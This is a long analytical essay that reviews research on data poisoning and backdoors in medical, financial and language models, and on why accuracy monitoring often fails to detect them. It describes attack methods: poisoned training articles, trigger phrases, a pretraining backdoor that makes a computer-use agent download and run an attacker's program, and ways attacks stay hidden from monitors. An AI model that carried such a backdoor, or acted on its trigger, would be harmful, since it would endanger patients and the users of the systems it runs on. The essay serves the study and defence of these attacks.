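The researchers then tested the poisoned models on two much larger outside collections, CheXpert and MIMIC. They used a score that is positive when a group's rate of missed pneumonia rises faster than the overall rate as the attacker changes more labels. For patients aged 60 to 80, the score was 2.54 on the original collection and about 2.4 on both outside ones, so an outside test could reveal the attack. For the youngest group, it fell from 3.85 to −0.87 on CheXpert and −0.08 on MIMIC. It fell because neither outside collection contained any children,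 and the model was no safer for them. A hospital that relied on these 420,000 outside images when buying the program would have no evidence about how it performs on children.

The paper calls the attacks undetectable because they leave overall performance intact. This is plausible for a small group but not for one as large as all female patients. The overall miss rate is an average over everyone with pneumonia. If women were 40% of those patients and the program missed 30 percentage points more of them, the overall miss rate would rise by 12 points. The paper's score doesn't show this, because it measures only the gap between the group and the whole. Even for children, a separate sensitivity figure would expose the attack if the test set contained enough children with confirmed pneumonia.

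### Warfarin doses

The best-known medical poisoning experiments are much less subtle. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much causes bleeding and too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) poisoned linear models that predict a patient's warfarin dose from genetic and clinical data. In one type of model, training data that was 20% poison changed the predicted dose by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth. With 8% poison, the median change was 75%.

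An ordinary error score would have shown this damage, because the attacker explicitly aimed to maximize the average squared error across all patients. Anyone who compared the predictions with the correct doses for a clean group of patients would have seen that the model was useless. The correct dose is also relatively easy to establish, because doctors measure how quickly a patient's blood clots and adjust the prescription.

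*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) used a more realistic amount of poison. The warfarin dataset had 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of the data on average, and the researchers added 2% poison. The median error across seven types of model rose by 30%, from 8.49 to 11.07. The number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by 21%. Huber regression, which gives less weight to extreme examples, was almost unaffected.

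A test on clean data would also have shown this damage, but only to someone who knew what error to expect. Published models had errors of around 8.5, so a careful team could have noticed that its own model was worse. A team working on a new drug would have no published models to compare against. Müller and colleagues point out that it also couldn't rely on a test set split off from the same poisoned data.

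Their defence, iTrim, improves on TRIM, which requires the user to guess how much of the data is poisoned. iTrim tries a series of guesses. The training error falls steeply as TRIM removes more poison, then almost levels off once all the poison is gone. iTrim chooses the guess where the error levels off. On the warfarin data, it brought the median error back to 8.51 and restored the number of acceptable doses.

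TRIM worked well because the poison was extreme. The attack changed patients' very high or very low recorded doses to the opposite end of the permitted range, so these records fitted the model far worse than genuine ones. Poison that fits a local exception the model has learned doesn't stand out in this way, which is why TRIM was unreliable against subpopulation attacks.

### A trigger made of missing values

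Hospital records have many gaps, because staff in an emergency can't measure everything every hour. Joe, Park and colleagues used these gaps as a trigger in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (2022). They attacked four types of model that predict whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital, trained on records from a Boston medical centre.

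Each record covers 17 clinical variables, such as blood pressure, over 48 hours, or 816 cells in all. On average, 57% of the cells are empty. Software fills them with the last known value or a default, and a second table, called a mask, records which values staff measured and which the software filled in. The models also receive the mask because it improves their predictions. The attackers' trigger was a particular pattern in the mask. They used a neural network trained on genuine masks to generate a natural-looking mask, applied it to a small share of the training records and reversed their outcomes.

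In the linear model, poisoning 0.4% of the training data gave an attack success rate of 98%. The same researchers' earlier attack, which altered the clinical values themselves, had needed 3%. They also measured how well the models ranked patients who died above those who survived, using a score from 0 to 1 on which random guessing gets 0.115. When they poisoned 2% of the records, the score fell by an average of only 0.01 on ordinary patients, but by up to 0.45 on patients whose records contained the trigger, which put it below random guessing.

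The clean and poisoned models also gave almost the same probabilities for ordinary patients, with calibration curves that differed by at most 0.04. A monitor that fills in missing labels with the model's own probabilities, as Prati and de Faria's does, would therefore have little evidence of the poisoning.

The attackers could poison only a limited share of the records without being noticed. Only 13.5% of the training patients had died, so relabelling deaths as survivals in 5% of the records left too few correctly labelled deaths to learn from, and performance on ordinary patients visibly declined. The attack also works only if the model uses the mask. Someone must later impose the same pattern on the victim's record by deleting some measurements and filling in others, which probably requires access to the hospital's systems.

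Deaths in hospital are recorded promptly, so ground truth is less of a problem here than in cancer screening, but the recorded outcomes can still be misleading. If the backdoor makes the model predict death for a patient who would have survived anyway, doctors may give that patient extra care. When the patient survives, the false alarm looks like a correct warning that saved them, and nobody can find out what would have happened without it.

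### Backdoors in medical images

Later research has moved to other ways of building medical models. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoored clinical language models also keep their accuracy on clean samples. In imaging, recent attacks exploit the fact that hospitals often share or outsource training.

*Secure yet fragile* tested backdoors in federated learning, using several training methods and three collections of medical images. With the standard method, which averages the participants' updates, the attack success rate reached 99.93% on one collection and 100% on another. With FedPer, the attack success rate was 0% on one collection, but the method remained highly vulnerable on another. A method that resists a backdoor on one kind of scan therefore may not resist it on another.

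*BAPLe++* (2026) considers a hospital that adapts a large, general medical model to its own task. Instead of retraining the whole model, the hospital can use a "prompt", a small learned addition that changes the model's behaviour. A dishonest service could take the hospital's clean, correctly labelled data and return a prompt with a backdoor, or an attacker could publish such a prompt online for others to download. The hospital would not find the backdoor by rechecking its data, confirming that the underlying model is the original one, or validating on clean images.

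A hidden trigger can also serve as a watermark. *StealthMark* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to prove who owns a model that outlines organs or tumours on scans. When the trigger is present, the model's probabilities shift slightly, but not enough to change the outline. The owner can then recover a scannable code by analysing which parts of the image influenced the output. With one widely used model, the watermark worked more than 95% of the time and reduced performance by less than 1%. Even a hospital with a perfect outline for every scan could not find this trigger by counting errors, because the trigger doesn't change the model's outlines. A search of the model's internals might find it, but the hospital would still have to determine whether it was a watermark or an attack.

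The same paper describes a weakness of cruder triggers. Medical images often contain black borders, text and patches of noise that resemble the triggers researchers use. These features can activate a backdoor by accident, causing errors on ordinary patients and giving the hospital a chance to notice.

### Loans, fraud and outcomes that take time

Studies of financial data have measured damage with labels that were already available. The 2018 paper on warfarin also poisoned a model trained on loans from Lending Club, an online lending platform. That model predicted the interest rate, which the lender knows on the first day, rather than whether the borrower would repay. *CatBack* (2025) tests backdoors on tabular data, including records of card fraud and bank marketing. It compares the poisoned model's accuracy on clean records with that of an unpoisoned model, and calculates the attack success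 rate on triggered records. Both calculations use archived data in which every outcome is already known.

Accuracy on clean records is a weak test of an attack's stealth when the important cases are rare, as in card fraud. An attack could ruin detection of ordinary fraud and barely change accuracy.

Archived labels also hide the advantage an attacker gains by causing errors that the victim can't observe. Suppose poison makes a lender's model approve bad risks from one town. The borrowers default over the following months, and the lender eventually learns of the damage. If the poison instead makes the model refuse reliable borrowers from that town, the lender never learns that they would have repaid. Tests on archived data count both errors the same because researchers already know who repaid.

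In medical screening the directions are reversed, because a false alarm leads to further tests and a false all-clear does not. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would cause whichever error the institution doesn't follow up.

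## Poisoned language models when no answer key exists

An institution that gives medical advice through a language model usually doesn't follow up on any of the answers. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, its developers train it on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. They then tune it on smaller collections so that it answers questions and refuses dangerous requests.

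An X-ray program chooses from a fixed list of findings, but a language model asked about back pain can give thousands of acceptable answers. Nobody labels its answer as right or wrong. A reviewer must decide, for instance, whether a missing warning counts as an error. The patient's later health is weak evidence of the answer's quality, because back pain often goes away by itself and the patient may have ignored the advice.

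Most systems also choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a sound answer one time and a harmful one the next. Someone has to judge many answers to a question to estimate how often the model gets it wrong. Developers mostly rely instead on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, often multiple-choice, with an answer key. These benchmarks cover a tiny part of what patients ask.

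### False articles in the training text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of training text. They first sorted its sources by how easily an outsider could add false material. They classed PubMed, the US government's library of medical research, as stable because experts review what goes into it, and Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, as vulnerable. Most of The Pile's medical content came from PubMed, but Common Crawl supplied a significant share.

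The researchers used an older OpenAI model to write fake research articles that contradicted accepted medical practice. Generating 50,000 of them cost less than $100. They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), replacing 0.5% or 1% of the training text with fake articles about general medicine, medications or neurosurgery. Later experiments used less poison and larger models, with 4 billion parameters. In the smallest attack, false claims about vaccines made up 0.001% of the text, which was one million tokens out of 100 billion, or about 2,000 articles.

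To measure the harm, Alber and colleagues gave each model the start of a sentence, such as a vaccine's name followed by "may cause", and let it write the rest. Human reviewers read hundreds of passages from the poisoned and clean models and judged whether each one could hurt a patient. Even the smallest attack significantly increased the share of harmful passages.

Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* gives the increase as 4.8 percent, which probably means percentage points rather than a relative rise. TechSpot reports that over 7% of this model's answers contained incorrect information, so a rise of 4.8 percentage points would put the clean model's rate at probably between 2% and 3%. If the rise were relative, the two models would differ by only about a third of a percentage point, and reviewers would have needed tens of thousands of passages to detect that. TechSpot also reports that the poisoned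 models produced more harmful content on medical subjects the attack had not targeted.

None of this affected the benchmark scores. The five medical benchmarks contained about 6,500 questions, and the largest drew its 4,183 questions from a collection covering more than 2,000 topics, which is roughly two questions per topic. If the poison had turned ten correct answers about vaccines into wrong ones, the combined score would have fallen by only 0.15 percentage points. The unchanged scores are weaker evidence about large commercial models, because small models tend to do badly on medical exams and a score close to guessing can't fall far.

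The researchers also tried three common remedies on the poisoned models. They instructed the models to follow evidence-based medicine, supplied a relevant PubMed abstract with each prompt, and trained the models further on 16,407 medical questions with answers. None significantly reduced the harm. However, the models had never learned to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on an assistant trained to do so.

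Attackers can also plant false material in the documents supplied to a model. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested this on the collection that a medical model consults. With a clean collection, GPT-4o correctly answered about 90% of true-or-false questions on one set of chest X-rays. Under the stronger of two attacks, it answered 78% to 80% correctly. For tools that retrieve documents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes malicious instructions hidden in those documents as often more pressing than data poisoning.

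An attacker who can alter the model itself doesn't need false articles. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes inserting false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's parameters. The researchers checked 1,025 such facts and found that the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that clinical researchers often share pretrained models. One altered model could therefore reach several hospitals.

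### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed screening the model's answers for false claims. Their method uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as two concepts and the relation between them, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache". It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the answer and extracts its medical claims in the same three-part form.
2. A second model converts each concept and relation into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. The program uses these to find the closest entries in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". Exact matches take priority.
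3. The program looks for the resulting fact in the graph. If the graph doesn't contain it, the program treats the claim as false and flags the passage.
4. If the claim contains a negation, the program reverses the verdict. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" matches "aspirin / may treat / hemorrhagic stroke". The graph has no such fact, so the program accepts the negated claim as true.

The graph, named BIOS, came from software that extracted facts from PubMed. After the researchers removed synonyms, it held 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts.

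The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports a recall of 91.9% and a precision of 80.3%. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of harmful passages that are flagged, and precision is the share of flagged passages that are harmful. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a precision of 81.3%, but this doesn't fit the F1 score of 85.7% that both sources give.

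The check would perform worse in use than these figures suggest. Combined with its accuracy of 78.1%, they imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful, so flagging every passage would have given a precision of 71%. They also imply that the check flagged about 56% of the harmless passages. If a model wrote 1,000 answers and 70 were harmful, the check would flag about 64 of those and about 525 of the 930 harmless ones, so only 11% of its warnings would be correct.

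When tested on claims taken directly from the graph and on scrambled versions of them, the program was right 99.4% of the time. Most of its errors on real text must therefore come from extracting the claims or from gaps in the graph, rather than from matching.

A test with a second graph, the Unified Medical Language System, showed how much gaps matter. This graph links terms from more than 200 medical vocabularies but contains few other relations. For example, it has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy. With this graph, recall rose to 94.5% because the program rejected almost everything. The published figures imply that it flagged about 92% of harmless passages.

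BIOS probably has the most gaps for rare diseases, which have fewer articles to extract facts from, and for treatments introduced after it was compiled. Suppose a new drug works for a rare disease, and the graph contains both but no link between them. The program would flag the true claim that the drug treats the disease and accept the false claim that it does not. If the drug is missing from the graph, the program may substitute the most similar drug and judge a claim about that one instead.

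Even with a complete graph, the program can't notice that an answer omits a warning, because it checks only the claims the answer makes. The graph itself may also be poisoned. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether a malicious actor could use a language model to corrupt graphs built from medical papers.

### What 250 documents can do

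The vaccine attack used about 2,000 articles, but the researchers described its size as a share of the training text. On that basis, they estimated that attacking Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. If the number of articles matters rather than their share, 2,000 might be enough for a model of any size.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered for a much simpler behaviour. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, generally giving larger models more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest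 model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The planted backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant that the text had visibly deteriorated, and the successful attacks produced increases of more than 200, so a reader needs no medical expertise to recognise such output.

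Two other backdoors followed the same pattern. One made a model switch from English to German, and the other, planted during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning experiments, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

The backdoor result does not show that 250 documents could give a model a false belief about a drug. An unusual trigger phrase appears almost nowhere in clean text, so adding more clean text does not contradict the poison. False claims about a common vaccine are contradicted by many true ones, and a larger collection usually contains more true claims. A false belief also has to affect answers to ordinary questions that contain no trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the tuning that turns a model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further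 training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

### A backdoor that survives clean tuning

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more complex backdoor behaviour survives later training on clean data. The team, from Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then tuned each model on clean data only to be an agent that operates a computer by issuing commands. The backdoor made the agent issue a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server. In the most successful version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which can occur in a user's request without the attacker's help.

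The paper's main result for the largest model is an attack success rate of 92.7%, averaged over three training runs. For each of 995 test requests, the researchers generated 32 responses and counted a success if at least one contained the malicious command. Of the individual responses, 50.9% contained it. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the rates were 10.5% of requests and 1.8% of responses. Counting by request makes sense if an attacker gets many attempts and needs only one to work, but it can make an uncommon behaviour look almost universal. If every response had an independent 10% chance of containing the command, 97% of requests would count as successes.

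The clean tuning barely weakened the file-path backdoor, whose success rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The tuned agents never issued the command on a standard set of requests without the trigger.

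The poison was also hard to recognise. The 92.7% rate came from documents that described the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent produced only 3.2%, so a filter that looks for such conversations would remove the less effective kind of poison.

Hu and colleagues could automatically search every response for the command, but subtly wrong medical advice has no fixed string to search for. The paper does not establish whether such behaviours can also survive tuning.

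### Shifting a model's opinions

The closest test of subtle beliefs concerned brand preferences. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that favoured one company over its competitor, such as Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

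A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's company 52.5% of the time. This rose to 63.7% with 0.001% poison and 71.5% with 0.1%. Tuning on clean data then removed most of the effect, leaving the poisoned models 2.3 and 2.6 percentage points above a clean tuned model. Each pair of companies had only 20 test questions, so differences this small could be due to chance.

After tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the poison's effect at the highest poison rate, and larger models kept less. In the study by Hu and colleagues, by contrast, the backdoor was strongest in the largest model. The cause of this difference is unclear because the poison instilled a preference in one study and a command tied to a trigger in the other.

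Graf and colleagues also estimated how much poison could reach a training set through comments on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of pages in a sample from Common Crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages, which software could do.

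Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed the poison from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change beliefs. A false claim can survive rewriting because its harm comes from its meaning rather than its exact wording.

### The number of poisoned examples or their share

The brand experiment allows a rough comparison, although it was not designed for one. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a larger model saw more poisoned text at the same poison rate. The table shows results before tuning, ordered by the approximate amount of poison.

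| Model size (parameters) | Share of poison | Poisoned tokens | Added preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Similar amounts of poison had similar effects in some models even when its share of the training data differed tenfold, but other pairs match less well. About 520,000 poisoned tokens added 11.2 points in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, while about 600,000 added 16.0 points in a 150-million-parameter model. Model size and the amount of clean text changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Web text may also contain few direct comparisons of these companies, in which case little of the clean data contradicted the poison.

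The study of agents can't settle the question because all its training sets were the same size, but it does suggest that 250 documents is not a general threshold. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare string as the trigger, only 1.4% of requests led the tuned agent to issue the command at least once in 32 attempts.

Adding clean data can also strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". The training set also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When the researchers added the patch to new pictures of those four digits, the model classified only 9.8% of them as "7". They then repeated the training with 9,000 additional pictures of 0 to 4, correctly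 labelled and without the patch, and the rate rose to 60.5%.

In the first training set, every picture of 0 to 4 had both the patch and the false label, so the classifier could predict the label from either the digit or the patch. Once clean pictures were added, only the patch predicted the false label. The same thing happened in a language model with a backdoor meant to make it answer in German whenever a user gave the name Michael. When trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the model never answered in German in response to the name. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raised the rate to 72%.

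Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple formula for L, the strength of the backdoor on a scale from 0 to 1:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The similarity q is 1 if the clean examples involve exactly the same task as the poison and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants c and a represent how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the trigger and to the task, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values, c = 1,500 and a = 50, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. With only 100 poisoned examples, the strength can't exceed 0.06 however much clean data the developer adds.

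The formula therefore includes a minimum number of poisoned examples, but it does not account for why a very large amount of poison sometimes works without clean data. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which dilution did weaken an attack, including one on human preference ratings that failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned. Their own language-model experiments involved fine-tuning two small models, so the effect may not occur in pretraining.

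A hospital that adapts a language model to its own records first needs a way to test data from a supplier. It could fine-tune a spare copy of the model on the supplier's examples alone and find nothing wrong, yet still create a working backdoor when it mixes those examples with its own clean records.

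## Why accuracy monitoring misses these attacks

The usual case against accuracy monitoring is that an average over all patients hides harm to a few of them. That isn't enough, because a hospital can calculate more than one average. The full argument has six premises:

1. The damage is too small to notice in the overall figures.
2. Only the attacker knows which group to check.
3. Labels arrive after the harm.
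4. The cases a model misses are the least likely to get a label.
5. The test data may come from the same poisoned source as the training data.
6. If somebody does notice the errors, an innocent explanation is available.

All six have exceptions. An example with invented numbers helps to find out how much each one matters.

### A year of cancer screening

Suppose a program reads 100,000 scans a year. Cancer is present in 500 of them, and 20 of those are in the group an attacker has targeted. A clean program would detect 90% of cancers in every group. The poisoned one detects 50% in the targeted group and 90% elsewhere, so it misses 8 more cancers a year.

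Those 8 errors lower overall accuracy by 0.008 percentage points. If the program also wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans, it raises nearly 5,000 false alarms a year, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 70. Overall sensitivity is a better measure, but it falls only from 90% to 88.4%. With 500 cancers, sensitivity has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of 1.3 points, so the drop is about 1.2 standard errors. A monitoring threshold that falsely flags only 0.3% of clean programs would catch this attack about 5% of the time.

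However, the hospital can detect the attack by calculating sensitivity for each group. Of the 20 cancers in the targeted group, a clean program would find about 18 and the poisoned one about 10. An alarm set to go off at 13 or fewer detections would do so about 94% of the time if the program is poisoned and 0.24% of the time if it is clean. Dilution therefore hides the attack only if the hospital doesn't check the targeted group separately.

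A hospital that doesn't know which group an attack targets can check many groups and still catch most attacks. Suppose it watches 200 groups with 20 cancers each, such as the patients of one clinic or one scanner. These groups must overlap, because there are only 500 cancers. If they were independent, an alarm set at 13 or fewer detections would go off for at least one group in 38% of years with a clean program. Lowering the threshold to 11 cuts that to about 1% and still catches 75% of attacks.

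Damage can also spread to groups that are easier to name. When Kulkarni and colleagues falsified the pneumonia labels of male patients aged 20 and under, their model also missed more pneumonia in female patients of that age. A hospital could have noticed the attack by checking all young patients together. They point out that missing demographic records make the attack harder to detect, while an attacker can still use another model to infer age or sex from the images. The hospital could fill in those records with the same kind of model, but this wouldn't help it find a group that matches no recorded attribute, such as a cluster in a network's internal representation.

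The size of the group affects detection much more than the number of groups. If the targeted group has only two cancers a year, the strictest rule is to raise an alarm only when the program misses both. The poisoned program would do that in 25% of years, and a clean one in 1%. A hospital watching 200 groups of this size would expect two false alarms a year. Waiting for 20 cancers would take ten years, and the hospital would probably have replaced the program by then.

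### When the missed cancers have no labels

So far we have assumed that the hospital knows about every cancer. In practice, it investigates the scans that the program flags. If it never learns about cancers in the other scans, every cancer it knows about is one the program detected, so measured sensitivity is 100% with or without the poisoning.

The hospital could still notice that the group has fewer confirmed cancers than usual, about 10 instead of 18. But the number of cancers also varies from year to year. If cases are independent and the number follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 20, the hospital must set its alarm to go off at 7 or fewer confirmed cancers to keep false alarms rare. With that threshold, it catches the attack 22% of the time, even though it is watching the right group.

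If half of the missed cancers are later found through symptoms, an alarm that goes off at five known misses catches 59% of attacks. The hospital could also check a random sample of the scans that the program cleared.

| What the hospital can observe | Alarm rule | Fires if poisoned | Fires if clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 cancers, but not their groups | 430 or fewer detected | 5% | 0.3% |
| All 20 cancers in the targeted group | 13 or fewer detected | 94% | 0.2% |
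| All cancers in 200 groups of 20 | 11 or fewer detected in a group | 75% | 1% |
| Detected cancers in the targeted group and half of the missed ones | 5 or more known misses | 59% | 0.3% |
| Only detected cancers in the targeted group | 7 or fewer confirmed | 22% | 0.3% |
| All cancers in a targeted group with two a year | Both missed | 25% | 1% |

Delay, by contrast, makes the alarm later but no less reliable. If the last missed cancers take two years to surface, the hospital has complete results for the first year only at the end of the third. By then, the program has missed 24 extra cancers instead of 8. The first missed cancers may surface within months, though, and even a late alarm protects future patients.

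### Shared test data and innocent explanations

A test set from the poisoned archive can contain the attacker's false labels, but these hide the damage only if they follow a pattern that the program can learn, such as a trigger. Suppose the attacker instead relabelled a random half of the group's cancers as healthy. There is no pattern that separates these cancers from the rest, so the program also misses about half of the cancers that kept their correct label, and the group's measured sensitivity is still 50%.

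Poisoning can be hard to recognize when the errors it causes resemble known health inequalities. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical radiology program that misses early lung cancers in particular demographic groups, and nobody raises an alarm because of this resemblance. As a real example of a lasting disparity, the paper cites a formula for estimating kidney function whose adjustment for race delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation for decades, until the adjustment was removed in 2022. The formula was never secret, so a harmful disparity can last a long time even when people are able to inspect its cause.

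A hospital doesn't need to know why a program misses half of the cancers in a group of patients before it stops using the program for that group. A wrong explanation matters more when the hospital retrains the program. If the team blames a change in its patients and retrains on the old archive plus some recent scans, the poisoned data stays in the training set.

In the screening example, missing labels harm detection most, reducing the catch rate from 94% to 22% even when the hospital watches the right group. Dilution and not knowing the target matter mainly when the targeted group is very small. The other three premises are weaker. Delay raises the number of victims, independent data that include the targeted group solve the problem of a shared source, and an innocent explanation matters only after someone notices the errors. Accuracy monitoring is therefore a reasonable defence where every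 case gets a prompt label and the groups are fairly large, as with deaths in hospital, but a poor one for rare cancers and refused loans.

### How a missed case becomes training data

A missed cancer can also corrupt the next version of the program. If a radiologist accepts the program's all-clear, he or she reports no finding. Software may then turn the report into a label, as it did for CheXpert, and the scan enters the next training set as a healthy example from the targeted group. In this way, hospital staff can unknowingly add to the false labels the attacker supplied.

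*Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022) describes the general form of this loop, in which algorithms' diagnostic decisions become clinical data that affect future algorithms. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) reported that such loops had appeared in predictive policing but none had yet been observed in health care. Both papers discuss ordinary bias, not attacks. Abtahi and colleagues add the case of an AI scribe, a program that writes up patient visits and may later retrain on its own notes.

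The loop can maintain, weaken or strengthen the poison. Suppose the attacker relabelled half of the group's cancers as healthy, and the resulting program misses half of the new ones. If no missed cancer ever surfaces, half of the new cancers get false labels, and the share of false labels stays the same as the archive grows. If half of the missed cancers surface, only a quarter of the new ones get false labels, so the poison slowly weakens. But a program that always gives the more likely answer might learn from 60% false labels and then miss nearly every cancer in the group. Almost all of the group's new cancers would then get false labels, and the poison would strengthen.

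An experiment on photographs confirms that a bias can grow while accuracy improves. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) repeatedly trained an image classifier on a dataset that grew over 90 rounds from 50,000 images to 500,000, with many of the new images labelled by the classifier itself. A bias in how it labelled dogs increased, yet average accuracy rose by 2.4% when the classifier labelled half of the new images and by 1.6% when it labelled 80%. Accuracy improved because the dataset grew. The bias increased more when the dataset stayed at its original size. A hospital with a growing archive could likewise see its overall figures improve each year while results for one group got worse.

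Lenders have a different loop because the next model's data may include only approved loans, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes. A poisoned model that refuses reliable borrowers from one town leaves the next model with few or no records from that town, though it creates no false records of default. The same paper describes "self-negating" loops, in which people respond to a prediction and prevent the outcome. For example, when doctors act on a correct warning and prevent the outcome, the patient's record may make the warning look wrong.

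### Estimating accuracy without labels

Since the labels are the problem, researchers have tried to estimate a model's accuracy without them. One approach uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its chosen answer. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced a method called Average Thresholded Confidence:

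1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled reference cases. Suppose it is 90%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 90% of those cases exceed.
3. Count how many new, unlabelled cases exceed the same threshold. If 84% do, the estimated accuracy is 84%.

In their tests, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. However, *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) notes that such methods tend to overestimate accuracy when the new data differ naturally from the training data, for example because they come from a different population. Models can be very confident about inputs unlike any they have trained on. Roschewitz and Glocker therefore measure how far each new case lies from its 25 nearest training examples in the network's internal representation, and count unusually distant cases as wrong.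 Across 13 image tasks, this reduced the typical estimation error by 27% compared with the best existing method.

Another approach uses agreement between models. In the simplest version, a developer trains two copies of a model from different random starting points and estimates accuracy as the share of new cases on which they agree. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) avoids training a second full model by generating many variants of the last layer. The method records how much the most divergent variant usually disagrees with the model on familiar data, then raises an alarm if disagreement on new cases is unusually high. On tissue slides from a new hospital, where the researchers knew the model performed worse, the alarm detected the problem 89% of the time with 10 slides and 99% with 50. On heart disease records from other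 hospitals, the rates were 38% and 69% and varied widely between runs.

Drift alarms, the third approach, compare new inputs or outputs with older ones and go off when the two differ too much, but they do not estimate accuracy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers rely on such alarms even though drift is only weakly correlated with loss of performance. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found, conversely, that performance alone was a poor indicator of drift, in experiments that included the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It also found that detection depended heavily on the number of images.

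Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, showed how an alarm can go off when nothing is wrong. They applied 30 changes, such as blur and altered contrast, to the input images of two public chest X-ray models. An alarm based on the models' internal representations fired in 97% of tests, and one based on their output scores fired in 52%. The researchers then altered the representations only in directions that the final layer ignores, which left the outputs the same. The representation alarm fired in all six of these tests, and the output alarm in none. Both models fell short of the quality standard the researchers had set in advance, so the percentages may not apply to better models.

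### Why no method works for every change

Garg and colleagues also proved a limit on every method of this kind. Let p_s(x, y) be the distribution of inputs x and correct answers y in the labelled reference data, and p_t(x) the distribution of new inputs. Without further assumptions, a hospital that knows both distributions perfectly can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new cases if and only if the two distributions allow just one possible p_t(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input. This is because two populations can have identical inputs but different correct answers. A model gives the same outputs and confidence scores for both, but can be right more often in one than in the other.

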